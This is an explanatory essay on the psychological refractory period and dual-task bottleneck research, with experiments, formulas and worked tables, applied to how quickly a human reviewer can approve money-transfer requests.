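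Judging a money transfer requires more than recognising an animal in a photograph, so we can't assume that a reviewer could do it in half a second. People can tell whether a photograph contains an animal from the photograph alone, and they have been recognising animals all their lives. To judge a transfer, a reviewer usually needs facts that are not on the screen, such as whether the company owes the money and whether the employee who asked for it had permission. The reviewer has to read the name and the amount, remember or look up what they should be, and compare them.

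In drift-diffusion terms, evidence starts to build up only when the reviewer reaches a detail that distinguishes a good request from a bad one. If the only suspicious detail is the last digit of an account number, the drift is zero until the reviewer has read that digit and knows what it should be. A reviewer who lowers their threshold to save time may approve the transfer before checking that digit.

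## Two decisions in quick succession: the psychological refractory period

People can take in a second signal while responding to a first, but they usually cannot choose both responses at once. If a transfer request appears just after another, the person takes longer to answer it than if it had come alone. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period (PRP) effect. It occurs even when both decisions are very easy and involve different senses and parts of the body.

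### The standard experiment

In a PRP experiment, two signals follow each other closely and each needs its own response. A person might press a key to show whether a tone is high or low, then name a letter. Researchers vary the time between the onsets of the two signals, called the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). They measure each reaction time from the onset of its own signal, and usually tell people to prioritize the first signal.

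In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026) had 44 people judge whether a digit was odd or even, or whether a letter was a vowel or a consonant. Participants answered the first character with one of two keys on the left of the keyboard and the second with one of two keys on the right.

| SOA (ms) | First reaction time (ms) | Second reaction time (ms) |
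|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,063 | 1,425 |
| 450 | 1,011 | 1,194 |
| 1,000 | 975 | 964 |
| 2,000 | 967 | 849 |

The second response took 576 milliseconds longer at the shortest SOA than at the longest, while the first took only 96 milliseconds longer. Between SOAs of 450 and 50 milliseconds, each millisecond cut from the SOA added about 0.6 milliseconds to the second reaction time. Pashler notes that the increase often approaches a full millisecond, at which point the second response comes at a fixed time after the first signal, however early the second signal appears. The increase here was probably smaller because, at 450 milliseconds, some people had already finished the first decision when the second signal arrived.

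Researchers have found that the second response is delayed when the two responses use hands and eyes, hands and voice, hands and feet, or voice and feet. In a 1977 experiment by Brebner, a key pushed up against one finger of each hand, and people pressed each key back down. The second press was still late, even though a similarly direct link between signal and finger had removed the effect of extra alternatives in Leonard's experiment with vibrating plates.

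### From Telford to Pashler

Telford was apparently the first to demonstrate the effect, in 1931, and named it after the refractory period of nerve cells. The comparison is loose, because a nerve cell that has just fired does not respond to a normal stimulus, while a person still responds, but later.

During the Second World War, psychologists at Cambridge University's Applied Psychology Unit studied how people control machines by hand. According to a history published by HFES, a professional society for human factors research, they included Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and William Hick, who later experimented with ten lamps. In 1947 Craik pointed out that a task that looks continuous may consist of many separate decisions. For example, someone keeping a pointer on a moving target may correct its course in a series of steps.

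Welford turned this idea into a theory of the PRP effect in 1952. He proposed that people can choose only one response at a time, so the second choice has to wait for the first. He also thought people briefly monitor their own response after making it, which would delay the next choice further. These early experiments mostly used simple reactions, but Creamer and Borger separately showed in 1963 that the effect also occurs with choice reactions, using one visual signal and one sound. From the 1980s, Pashler and others tested which of the three stages (perception, response selection and execution) has to wait.

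### Why surprise does not explain the delay

The SOA usually varies from trial to trial, so people cannot predict exactly when the second signal will come and may be unprepared for an early one. A short wait also slowed the New Zealand volunteers who watched for a bull's-eye, even though they dealt with only one signal at a time.

In choice tasks, however, the delay remains when the timing is predictable. Bertelson used two lights, each beside its own key, and kept the SOA the same throughout a block of trials. People still answered the second light much later than usual, and varying the SOA at random made the delay only slightly longer. In an experiment by Pashler and Johnston, people who saw the first signal but did not have to respond to it answered the second almost as fast as usual, although its timing was just as uncertain. This suggests that the delay depends on having to deal with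 the first signal and that surprise alone would not produce it.

Simple reactions may be different because their speed depends heavily on being ready at the right moment. In 1959 Davis presented two signals 50 to 500 milliseconds apart, and people reacted more slowly to the second even when they could ignore the first. This happened with two visual signals and with one visual signal and one sound. Telford's original results may therefore have been partly due to surprise. The results from choice tasks are more relevant to approvals.

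### The bottleneck as a formula

The central bottleneck model makes one assumption about overlapping tasks, that response selection for the second signal cannot start until response selection for the first has finished. Perception and execution can overlap with anything in the other task. If *A* is the time for perception, *B* for response selection and *C* for execution, the second reaction time is:

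*RT*₂ = max(*A*₁ + *B*₁ − SOA, *A*₂) + *B*₂ + *C*₂

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second task, and max(…) is the larger of the two values in the brackets. The person takes *A*₂ to identify the second signal, and finishes selecting the first response *A*₁ + *B*₁ − SOA after that signal appears. Selecting the second response starts as soon as both are finished and takes *B*₂. Executing it takes a further *C*₂.

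Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 150 and execution 100. Either response would take 350 milliseconds on its own. With two signals, the first response still takes 350 milliseconds, but the time for the second depends on the SOA.

| SOA (ms) | Wait before the second selection (ms) | Second reaction time (ms) | Time from first signal to second response (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
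| 0 | 150 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 100 | 450 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 400 | 500 |
| 150 | 0 | 350 | 500 |
| 300 | 0 | 350 | 650 |

At any SOA up to 150 milliseconds, the second response comes 500 milliseconds after the first signal, so showing the second signal earlier only lengthens the wait between that signal and its response. At SOAs of 150 milliseconds or more, the person has finished selecting the first response by the time they identify the second signal, so the second response is not delayed.

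The model also predicts how much time people save by overlapping two tasks. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, gave 26 people two difficult choices. They had to choose where to look based on which of eight sounds they heard, and which finger to press based on which of eight colours they saw. At an SOA of 300 milliseconds, the first response took about 1,088 milliseconds and the second took 1,607 milliseconds. At an SOA of 1,500 milliseconds, the second response took 1,072 milliseconds, about the same as when people did that task on its own.

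If people had started on the second signal only after completing the first response, the second reaction time at the short SOA would have been 1,088 − 300 + 1,072 = 1,860 milliseconds. The actual time was about 250 milliseconds shorter. According to the formula, this saving is the time to execute the first response plus the time to perceive the second signal (*C*₁ + *A*₂), because only these two stages overlap with the other task's selection.

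Hirsch and colleagues estimated the same quantity by calculating, for each trial, how long before or after the first response the second signal appeared. The second reaction time rose steeply only if the signal came more than about 310 milliseconds before the first response. They concluded that people finish choosing the first response about 300 milliseconds before making it. In the formula, though, the 310 milliseconds also include the time needed to perceive the second signal. If that takes 100 milliseconds, people finish choosing only about 200 milliseconds before they respond.

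### Pashler's four predictions

Pashler compares response selection to the only teller in a bank. If two customers arrive one after the other, the second has to wait until the teller is free. Pashler derives four predictions about what happens when one part of either customer's visit takes longer. The table applies them to the worked example, lengthening each stage in turn by 40 milliseconds.

| What takes 40 ms longer | At the bank | Added to second reaction time at SOA 0 (ms) | Added at SOA 300 (ms) |
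|---|---|---|---|
| Perception or selection in the first task | The first customer keeps the teller busy for longer | 40 | 0 |
| Execution of the first response | The first customer counts the money slowly after leaving the window | 0 | 0 |
| Perception of the second signal | The second customer fills in a deposit slip slowly while waiting | 0 | 40 |
| Selection of the second response | The second customer spends longer with the teller | 40 | 40 |

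Karlin and Kestenbaum, and later Smith, lengthened the first selection by increasing the number of alternatives in the first task. At short SOAs, this slowed both responses by about the same amount, as predicted. The test is not ideal because extra alternatives also make the tasks harder to prepare for, but natural variation between trials supports the same prediction. When someone is slow with the first response, they tend to be slow with the second as well, and this correlation gets stronger as the SOA shrinks.

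Pashler and Christian made the first response take longer to carry out. Depending on the first signal, people pressed one key or a sequence of three, and they answered the second signal by speaking. They made the first key press at about the same time in both cases. The sequence took 489 milliseconds longer to finish than the single press, but it delayed the spoken response by only 64 milliseconds. People had therefore chosen what to say while their fingers were still moving. The model predicts no delay, and Pashler suggests that the 64 milliseconds arose because people occasionally had to correct the sequence, which would briefly occupy the bottleneck again.

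A dim second signal takes longer to perceive, but several experiments have confirmed that dimming it slows the second response less at short SOAs than at long ones. At short SOAs, the extra perception time overlaps with time people would have spent waiting to make the second decision anyway.

McCann and Johnston tested the remaining prediction, about the selection of the second response, by showing people shapes of different sizes as the second signal. In one condition, the sizes matched the order of the keys, and in the other they shuffled the pairing. Shuffling slowed the second response by about 60 milliseconds, regardless of the SOA.

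This result distinguishes the model from a rival in which people can choose two responses at once but can execute only one at a time. In the rival model, the second reaction time would be max(*A*₁ + *B*₁ + *C*₁ − SOA, *A*₂ + *B*₂) + *C*₂, which is 450 milliseconds with the times in the worked example and an SOA of zero. Adding 60 milliseconds to the second selection would not change this, because the person would still finish choosing before the first movement ended. McCann and Johnston found that the second reaction time still rose by the full 60 milliseconds at short SOAs, so a limit on execution alone cannot explain the delay.

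### Reading and remembering during the wait

Pashler also tested perception without asking for a fast second response. People pressed a key in response to a tone and looked for a green T among green Os and red Ts. The letters appeared briefly before a pattern covered them, so anyone who dealt with the tone before looking would have missed them. People were almost as accurate when the letters appeared 50 milliseconds after the tone as when the delay was 650 milliseconds. De Jong and Sweet found larger drops in accuracy in similar experiments, especially when they put unusual emphasis on answering the tone quickly. But people can evidently recognise familiar shapes while choosing another response.

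Brain scans by Yue and colleagues, taken about every 0.2 seconds, much more often than usual, are consistent with this. When the sound came 300 milliseconds after the colour, activity in the auditory cortex peaked 350 milliseconds later than when the sound came alone. If people had heard the sound only after deciding about the colour, the shift would have been much larger. But in a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active in many demanding tasks, activity related to one task followed activity related to the other.

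Harder judgements do seem to wait. When people had to compare the widths of two very similar boxes, or mentally rotate a character to see whether it was a mirror image, making the judgement harder added the same amount of time at short and long SOAs. Under the bottleneck model, this means that these operations need the stage that can handle only one task at a time.

Memory retrieval also has to wait until the first response has been chosen. Carrier and Pashler had people memorise pairs of items, then presented one item of a pair as the second signal and asked them to recall the other. People took longer over pairs they had studied less often, and this extra time was the same at every SOA. If they had been able to search their memory while choosing the first response, some of the extra time would have disappeared at short SOAs. Pashler concludes that the bottleneck probably covers memory retrieval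 generally. Storing new information may be affected too. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026) reports that choosing a key press interferes with memorising spoken material.

When requests arrive in quick succession, a person can do only some of the work on the second while it waits. They may recognise a familiar company name on it while still choosing a button for the first. But judging the second request also takes remembering and comparing, which probably have to wait for the first decision. The delay could be much longer than in the laboratory, because a decision about a real transfer may occupy the bottleneck repeatedly for several seconds.

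Making both requests the same kind would speed up the second response but not remove the wait. In the experiment by Hirsch and colleagues, people answered the second character 118 milliseconds faster when it called for the same judgement as the first, such as two digits in a row. But the SOA had about the same effect whether or not the judgement changed, so switching rules takes extra time but is not the reason for the wait.

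### The dispute over movement

A limit on movement may add to the delay, although it cannot be the whole explanation. In 1973 Keele proposed that after starting one movement, people are briefly unable to start another. His main evidence came from comparing simple and choice reactions as the second task. This was a weak test, because people can guess when to make a simple reaction, especially after a long SOA. Brain recordings by Sommer and colleagues later showed that people began preparing these simple responses early.

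Later experiments avoided this problem by changing the first movement. *Motor Limitation in Dual-Task Processing Under Ballistic Movement Conditions* (Ulrich and colleagues, 2006) varied how long that movement took by having people move a lever along a short or a long track. The average reaction time to the second signal was 653 milliseconds with the short track and 736 milliseconds with the long one, and the difference was greatest at short SOAs. Under the standard bottleneck model, the length of the first movement should not affect the reaction time to the second signal.

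There are two main explanations for the delay. Keele proposed that people choose the second response on time but cannot start the movement yet. Welford proposed that they start choosing it later because they are still monitoring their first response. Experimenters can test these explanations by making the second choice harder. If Keele is right, people can finish the harder choice while they wait to move, so only part of the extra time it takes should show up in the reaction time. If Welford is right, all of the extra time should show up.

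Bratzke, Rolke and Ulrich found that a less direct pairing of signals and responses slowed the second response by 165 milliseconds when the two signals started far apart, but by only 121 when they started close together. The reduction was larger when the first movement took longer, which supports Keele. But Jentzsch, Leuthold and Ulrich found support for Welford. In one of their conditions, the second signal appeared after the first response was complete, and people were still 40 milliseconds slower when the signals started 400 milliseconds apart than when they started 600 apart. Brain recordings indicated that this delay occurred before people began preparing the hand movement.

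*Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* (Jung, Martin and Ruthruff, 2020) compared trials with and without a first movement. People heard a tone and pressed a key if it was low or high, but did nothing if it was medium. They then pressed another key in response to an arrow. Left and right arrows had matching keys, while up and down arrows had arbitrary keys, which made the task harder.

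At the short SOA of 100 milliseconds, people took 110 milliseconds longer to respond to the arrow when they also had to press a key for the tone. In a second experiment with other participants, the difference was 69 milliseconds. Pressing a key for the tone also reduced the effect of the harder pairing, from 286 to 167 milliseconds in the second experiment. People apparently used part of a wait before the movement to finish choosing their response, as Keele's explanation predicts.

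The brain recordings in this study were less conclusive. They show when the brain begins to prepare one hand more than the other. Welford's explanation predicts that having to press a key for the tone will delay this moment, while Keele's predicts that, for easy choices, it will lengthen the time from this moment to the response. The study found no reliable delay, but it didn't find the longer time to respond either. With only 21 people in the first set of recordings and 14 in the second, it could easily have missed a real difference of less than 100 milliseconds.

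Most of the PRP effect remained when the first signal called for no movement. Shortening the SOA increased the second reaction time by 529 milliseconds when people pressed a key for the first signal and by 481 when they did not. In the second experiment, the increases were 685 and 610 milliseconds. The no-movement signal, a medium tone, still required a decision, since people had to recognise it and hold back. On these trials in the second experiment, the harder pairing added almost the same time at both SOAs (286 and 291 milliseconds), as the bottleneck model predicts. The second response therefore seems to wait a long time for response selection and then a much shorter time for movement. Sommer and colleagues found similar proportions with two choice tasks, where shortening the SOA from 700 to 100 milliseconds added 245 milliseconds before the hand's preparation began and 55 milliseconds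 after it.

Some researchers still think that response selection is not the bottleneck. In a 2019 review, Klapp, Maslovat and Jagacinski argue that people can choose two responses at once but can program the timing of only one, according to *Tracking down the bottleneck*, a summary by the Psychonomic Society. This theory does not easily explain a delay of almost half a second after a tone that needs no response, unless people often started to time a key press and then cancelled it. It also does not easily explain why McCann and Johnston's shuffled pairing added the same 60 milliseconds at every SOA.

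Experiments on stopping also bear on this dispute. Logan and Burkell had people press a key in response to a letter. On some trials, a tone told them to cancel that response and press a key with the other hand. When they managed to cancel the first response, the new one came without the usual delay. Logan and Burkell concluded that the delay must come from producing the first response. Pashler replies that the tone also interrupted the first decision, so the new response didn't have to wait for it. Other experiments by Logan suggest that a signal to change a response can cut short the judgement behind it. If Pashler is right, someone who sees an urgent warning while considering a request need not always finish that decision before reacting to the warning.

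In reply to the broader idea of a limit on movement, Pashler accepts that people have trouble moving two limbs independently. When Pashler and Christian asked for the second response with the other hand or a foot instead of the voice, people almost always finished the whole sequence of key presses before making it. But he argues that this difficulty matters little when each response is a single key press, because the first press is usually over before the person has chosen the second. In the worked example with both signals at once, the first response comes at 350 milliseconds and the person finishes choosing the second at 400.

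The later results suggest that this reply is mostly, but not completely, right. Jung and colleagues used single key presses and still found an extra delay of 69 to 110 milliseconds. Their participants used the same two hands for both tasks, which may have made the conflict worse. Someone who presses a button for each of two requests might lose up to a tenth of a second this way, but would lose several times as much waiting to choose.

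### Costs that the formula leaves out

People respond more slowly when they have to be ready for two tasks, even if the signals are far apart. Pashler's explanation is that people who have to keep two sets of rules in mind cannot prepare for either task as well as they could for one alone, and they may need more than a second after the first response to prepare fully for the next. This could explain why the second reaction time in the experiment by Hirsch and colleagues fell by another 115 milliseconds between SOAs of 1,000 and 2,000 milliseconds, even though most people had already finished the first task by then. The formula has no term for preparation, so it underestimates the response time if *A*, *B* and *C* come from people doing one task alone.

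The formula also implies that the second signal has no effect on the first response. Strobach, Schütz and Schubert (2015), in *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures*, checked this in 149 experiments that had analysed both the speed and the errors of the first response. In 100 of them, the first response was slower, less accurate or both at short SOAs. Some theories explain this by proposing that the two decisions share a limited capacity instead of being made one after the other.

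A bottleneck does not rule out such effects if people also change their strategy. Some hold back the first response until they have chosen the second, then make both together. Others may become more careful, trading speed for accuracy. Hirsch and colleagues' participants may have done this, since they took 96 milliseconds longer over the first response at the shortest SOA than at the longest, but made fewer errors (3.8 per cent compared with 6.0).

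Averages can also hide differences in the order in which people carry out the steps of two tasks. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) reanalysed brain recordings from 24 people who identified the colour of a square and then the pitch of a tone. They trained a computer model on trials with an SOA of 1,200 milliseconds to recognise three events in each task, which they labelled encoding, central and response. They then used the model to estimate the order of these events when the SOA was 300 milliseconds.

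The same kinds of events occurred at both SOAs, but at the short SOA their order varied between trials and between people. These differences were related to how fast and accurately people responded. The event labels are interpretations of patterns in the recordings, so a "central" event may not coincide exactly with response selection. But if the order varies this much, a formula with one fixed sequence can predict the average delay fairly well while still mispredicting many individual trials.

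## Whether practice removes the delay between two decisions

With enough training, some people can do two simple choice tasks at once almost as fast as they do either one alone. It is unclear whether they choose both responses at the same time or still choose one after the other, but so fast that the delay is hard to detect.

### Three explanations for the delay

Pashler considers the bottleneck a basic limit of the mind. In 1992 he wrote that practice "does not readily eliminate the fundamental bottleneck", even after thousands of trials (quoted in Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001, *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*).

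Two members of their team, David Meyer and David Kieras, had proposed that the delay is largely a strategy. In their theory, beginners work from a verbal description of the task, and practice turns it into direct rules, such as "if the tone is low, say 'one'". People who have such rules for both tasks can apply them at the same time. They may still hold one task back, for example because the experimenter told them to answer the first signal first. Hirsch and Koch (2024), in *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control*, explain that in this theory people can hold it back at any stage. Holding it back before response selection helps keep the two tasks from getting mixed up.

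According to the third explanation, capacity sharing, people can choose two responses at once, but each choice takes longer because the two share a limited capacity. Suppose again that perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 150 and execution 100, and that both signals appear together. If people divide their capacity equally, each selection runs at half speed and takes 300 milliseconds, so both responses come 500 milliseconds after the signals. If the first task gets 70 per cent of the capacity, its selection takes 214 milliseconds (150/0.7). The second task then gets the full capacity for the rest of its selection.

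| Capacity for the first task | First reaction time (ms) | Second reaction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (bottleneck) | 350 | 500 |
| 70% | 414 | 500 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The second reaction time is the same however people divide their capacity, because the two selections together need 300 milliseconds of full capacity. Only the first reaction time distinguishes the two theories. First responses often slow down at short SOAs, but changes of strategy could also explain that.

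In the table, sharing delays the first response without speeding up the second, which suggests a reason to do one task at a time. Fischer and Plessow (2015), in *Efficient multitasking*, argue that people have some control over how much they overlap the tasks. They report that people overlap two tasks more when most of the signals come close together, and that overlapping takes less mental effort than keeping the tasks strictly apart.

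Fischer and Plessow also describe evidence that people start on the second response before they finish the first. In one experiment, people pressed a left or right key to show the colour of a letter, then said "left" or "right" to show which letter it was. They pressed the key faster when the word they were about to say matched it. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that a signal can activate a response automatically, while the final choice still has to wait. Under either explanation, showing two requests at once with the same two buttons is risky, because a bad request might slow down the approval of a good one or cause a mistake.

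### Training until the cost almost disappears

Schumacher and colleagues designed their first experiment to make two tasks as easy as possible to do at once. People heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". They also saw a circle on the left, in the middle or on the right, and pressed a key with the matching finger of the right hand. The tone and circle appeared together, neither task had priority, and people could respond in either order. They earned half a cent for each correct response that beat a deadline based on their own earlier times.

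The experiment tested eight students but excluded one for making too many errors. After five sessions, they had done each task 2,064 times. In a third experiment, 11 other students trained for six sessions on a harder version, with four circle positions and a scrambled pairing of positions and fingers. The table shows how much longer people took when they did both tasks at once than when they did one task throughout.

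| Experiment | Task | Extra time in session 2 (ms) | Extra time in last session (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fingers | Tone and voice | 121 | 11 |
| Matching fingers | Circle and key | 46 | 4 |
| Scrambled fingers | Tone and voice | 522 | 96 |
| Scrambled fingers | Circle and key | 292 | 56 |

The remaining delays of 11 and 4 milliseconds were not statistically significant. But people made slightly more errors with the tones when they did both tasks (5.4 per cent compared with 3.1), so response times alone may slightly understate the interference between the tasks.

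People differed widely on the scrambled version, which the averages don't show. In the last session, doing both tasks together slowed five of the 11 people by an average of about 14 milliseconds, two by about 54 and four by about 165. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that some people are daring and let the tasks overlap, while others cautiously finish one first. However, the people with the largest slowdowns were also slow when they did one task alone. A bottleneck would produce the same pattern, because someone who takes longer over each choice also delays the other choice longer.

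In between, the students from the first experiment did the same two tasks under the usual PRP rules. The tone came 50 to 1,000 milliseconds before the circle, and they had to answer it first. A large delay returned at the shortest SOA, and errors on the circle task rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent. Schumacher and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the instructions caused the delay, but this does not rule out a bottleneck. These students normally answered the circle after about 280 milliseconds and the tone after about 450. With an SOA of 50 milliseconds, they would have answered the circle more than 100 milliseconds before the tone, so they had to wait whether or not they had a bottleneck.

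*Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice* (Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry, 2002) followed up this work with stricter tests. *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing* (Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne, 2005) describes the experiments. Nine people practised the tone and circle tasks separately for a day, then had up to seven sessions that included both together. Seven of them became as fast at the two tasks together as at each one alone. Across all nine, the average slowdown from doing both tasks together fell from about 50 milliseconds to about 10.

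During this training, people saw only six of the nine possible combinations of tone and circle. They later responded just as fast to the other three, so they had not simply memorised a double response to each combination.

The seven people who succeeded went on to harder versions of the tasks. In the original versions, people may have chosen a key for the circle before they identified the tone, so the two choices might never have competed. Hazeltine and colleagues therefore made the circle harder to pick out, until both tasks took about equally long. Doing both tasks together still slowed responses by only 19 milliseconds for the tone and 1 millisecond for the circle. The researchers concluded that the two tasks no longer shared a bottleneck.

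### A bottleneck too short to notice

Anderson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They used ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that can apply only one rule at a time and takes about 50 milliseconds for each. At first the model needs 13 steps for each task, including recalling the instruction, looking up the correct finger and checking the result. With practice it combines these into a single rule that leads directly from the circle's position to the finger. The bottleneck remains, but each task occupies it for only 50 milliseconds.

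Two such short stages would delay the tasks only slightly, even if both tasks take equally long on average. Suppose that identifying each signal takes between 65 and 195 milliseconds, with every time in that range equally likely. One task has to wait only if the person identifies its signal less than 50 milliseconds after the other one. This happens to each task on about 31 per cent of trials, and the wait then averages 27 milliseconds, so the average delay over all trials is only 8.4 milliseconds per task. Hazeltine and colleagues found delays of 19 and 1 milliseconds, which average 10.

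If selection took 150 milliseconds instead of 50, the same calculation would give a cost of 53 milliseconds per task. Cutting the selection time to a third therefore removes more than five-sixths of the cost even though the two choices still don't overlap, so a cost close to zero is poor evidence that the bottleneck has gone.

A better test is to start one task slightly before the other. If people can choose only one response at a time, a head start changes how often one choice has to wait for the other, and so should change the response times. Hazeltine and colleagues gave one task a 50-millisecond head start. According to *Dual-task Inference*, a page from Hazeltine's laboratory, this changed the time between the two responses but not the response times.

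Anderson and colleagues point to a small exception. People took 14 milliseconds longer to answer the tone when it came first, and the ACT-R model predicted 12. But the model also predicted a 7-millisecond difference in the key presses, which the data did not show. Hazeltine and colleagues had themselves calculated that a bottleneck of 20 to 30 milliseconds could have gone undetected. Differences this small cannot settle whether practice removes the delay, especially as Anderson and colleagues chose some of the model's timings while looking at the data.

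Brain recordings provide some support for the hidden bottleneck. *Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* used brain activity over the motor areas to mark the end of response selection. After five training sessions that gave priority to the first task, the delay was smaller, and shorter central stages were enough to explain this without assuming that people chose both responses at once.

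There is also evidence that people can avoid the bottleneck altogether. Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024), in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, cite experiments by François Maquestiaux and colleagues in which young adults practised one task alone and could then, under particular conditions, do it without waiting for the other task. Practice may therefore shorten response selection in most cases and make it unnecessary in a few.

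### Paying people to overlap their decisions

If the delay is a strategy, people should give it up when it costs them money. Researchers at Vanderbilt University tested this with 12 adults, who pressed a different key for each of eight sounds and said one of two made-up syllables when they saw a red or green disc. The disc appeared either with the sound or 300 milliseconds after it, but people always had to respond to the disc first.

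If participants could work on both tasks at once, they would start choosing the key as soon as they heard the sound, and a late disc would not delay the key press. But a participant who dealt with the disc first would press the key 300 milliseconds later if the disc came 300 milliseconds late. The researchers explained this to the participants with a diagram and paid them 7.8 cents for each correct key press that beat a deadline. When the disc was late, participants could reliably meet the deadline only by overlapping the tasks.

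They did not manage it. The key press came 208 milliseconds later with the late disc, and people made more mistakes. In a second version, with eight other people and a more generous deadline, it came 288 milliseconds later, almost exactly the full delay, with no loss of accuracy.

A third version gave nine people more practice, and the difference shrank to 137 milliseconds. But they had also begun to rush their responses to the disc. They responded 118 milliseconds sooner when it was late, and their accuracy fell from 88 to 75 per cent. Adding the 118 milliseconds to the 137 gives about 255, which is not reliably different from 300, so people were probably still doing one task after the other.

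This is good evidence that people cannot divide their capacity at will, but it does not show that the whole delay was unavoidable. People had nothing else to decide before the late disc appeared, so they could have started choosing the key then, even if they can make only one choice at a time. They seem to have kept themselves free for the disc, which was sensible if they could not interrupt a choice once started. The training was also short, at about 500 trials in the longest version, and both pairings were unnatural, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who have practised for thousands of trials.

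In Langsdorf, Darnstaedt and Schubert (2024), *On the localization of reward effects in overlapping dual tasks*, 23 people responded to a tone and then a digit. In half of the blocks, they could earn 72 euro cents for responding quickly and accurately to the tone. The chance of a reward cut reaction time to the tone from 726 to 690 milliseconds and reduced errors.

At an SOA of 100 milliseconds, the second response also became 27 milliseconds faster, although it was not rewarded. At 900 milliseconds it did not improve, as the bottleneck formula predicts. But the second response still took about 490 milliseconds longer at the shortest SOA than at the longest. The reward had reduced this delay by only about 29 milliseconds.

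### What recent training studies add

Practising two tasks together brings a benefit that practising them separately does not. Schubert and colleagues review an experiment in which three groups practised the same two tasks equally often. One group did the tasks together, another did them in separate blocks, and a third did one task at a time without knowing which would come next. In the final test, the impairment on the second task was 79 per cent lower in the group that had practised the tasks together than in the group with separate blocks, and 71 per cent lower in the group with unpredictable tasks.

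Schubert and colleagues think that people learn to keep both sets of rules ready from the start, so they no longer have to recall the second set after finishing the first task. If they are right, the bottleneck remains and practice shortens the changeover between tasks. First responses were no slower after joint practice, which fits this explanation and counts against the idea that people had learned to give more of their capacity to the second task.

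Some of this skill carries over to new tasks. When the researchers replaced one of the two tasks after training, the delay for people who had practised the tasks together was 35 or 69 per cent of the delay for those who had practised them separately, depending on which task was new. When both tasks were new, the only clear benefit was fewer errors. Training that kept changing the signals and pairings over 16 sessions worked better, reducing the delay to 36 per cent of the other group's.

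Training also helps people cope when the order of the tasks changes. In *Practice effects on dual-task order coordination and its sequential adjustment*, Strobach (2024) had people respond to a tone and a triangle presented in random order. At first, people took 114 milliseconds longer over the first response when the order differed from the previous trial. After four sessions of practising both tasks together, the extra time was 49 milliseconds, compared with 101 in people who had practised them separately.

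Telling people the order of two tasks beforehand does not remove the extra time they need when that order changes. In Assink and Strobach (2026), *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment*, a shape on the screen showed which task would come first. This extra time fell from 101 to 37 milliseconds over four sessions. The figures cover 17 of the 27 people who started, excluding three who did not finish and seven who made too many errors, so they may describe better-than-average performers.

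After nearly 2,900 trials with both tasks, these 17 people still took 815 milliseconds to make the first response and 949 to make the second. The students who trained with matching fingers for Schumacher and colleagues took less than 500 milliseconds for either response, after less practice. The tasks differed in several ways, but using two hands and a changing order probably contributed to the gap.

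Hirsch and Koch say that researchers still do not fully understand what causes the interference between two tasks. Some people reduced the delay from several hundred milliseconds to about 10, so a long delay is not inevitable. Explanations and money were not enough to remove it, so it is probably not just a habit that people can drop when they have a reason to. The most plausible explanation at present is that practice mainly shortens response selection and the switch between tasks, while instructions and caution can add to the delay. A few well-practised responses may need no selection.

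### What the successes have in common

The people who almost eliminated the delay had only three or four signals to learn in each task, and each signal always had the same correct response. They answered sounds aloud in one task and visual signals by hand in the other. They practised the same pair of tasks for about a week or more, and they could answer in either order.

A signal that resembles its response also helps. When Donders had people repeat a syllable, for example, they heard almost the same sound they had to make. In 1973 Greenwald and Shulman reported that the PRP effect disappeared with tasks of this kind, although others have disputed this. Strobach mentions more recent evidence that such tasks can avoid the bottleneck after little practice. Close resemblance is not essential after long training, since Hazeltine and colleagues still found very little slowing with a scrambled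 pairing of circles and fingers.

Approvals have few of these features. In the first experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, each tone came up almost 700 times, which was enough for people to link it directly to a word. A request that combines a new supplier, a new amount and a new reason may come up only once. Anderson and colleagues believe that practice could in principle turn any task into direct rules, but that a complex task would need an overwhelming number of them.

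A company could reproduce some of the other conditions. An approver could read one request on a screen and answer it with a key press, while hearing another and answering it aloud. The two requests would then not compete for the same sense or the same type of response. But the approver would probably still have to do the remembering and comparing for one request at a time.

Fischer and Plessow describe an older experiment that is the most encouraging example for approvals. Two people practised reading short stories while writing down dictated words, for an hour a day, five days a week, over 17 weeks. By the end they did both tasks almost as well together as separately, even though the content kept changing. However, the timing was loose enough for them to switch rapidly between reading and writing, so they may not have done both at once. Taking dictation also applies the same rule to every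 word and, unlike approval, does not require judging whether the content is true or sensible.

Practising with two streams of requests, especially in varied ways, might still make a reviewer faster at switching from one kind of request to another and at pressing the right button once they had decided. In the laboratory, this kind of training saved about 65 milliseconds when the order of the tasks changed. But it would not let a reviewer check two unfamiliar transfers at the same time.

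## The least time one approval can take

How quickly a person can approve a single request depends on what they have to know before pressing the button. They may press as soon as anything appears, respond to a coloured light, read the request first, or read it and consider whether the requested transfer makes sense. The first two take a fraction of a second, but reading even a few lines takes many seconds.

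### A model for adding up short steps

In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the Model Human Processor, which lets designers estimate such times without running an experiment. MIT's course notes *User Interface Design & Implementation* describe it as an engineering model that summarizes decades of psychology research. The model divides the work among three processors, which roughly match the stages of perception, response selection and execution. Each processor works in cycles, and a simple step takes one cycle.

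| Processor | What happens in one cycle | Typical time (ms) | Range (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | An image or sound becomes available to the mind | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Cognitive | The person makes one comparison or choice | 70 | 25 to 170 |
| Motor | The person makes one small movement | 70 | 30 to 100 |

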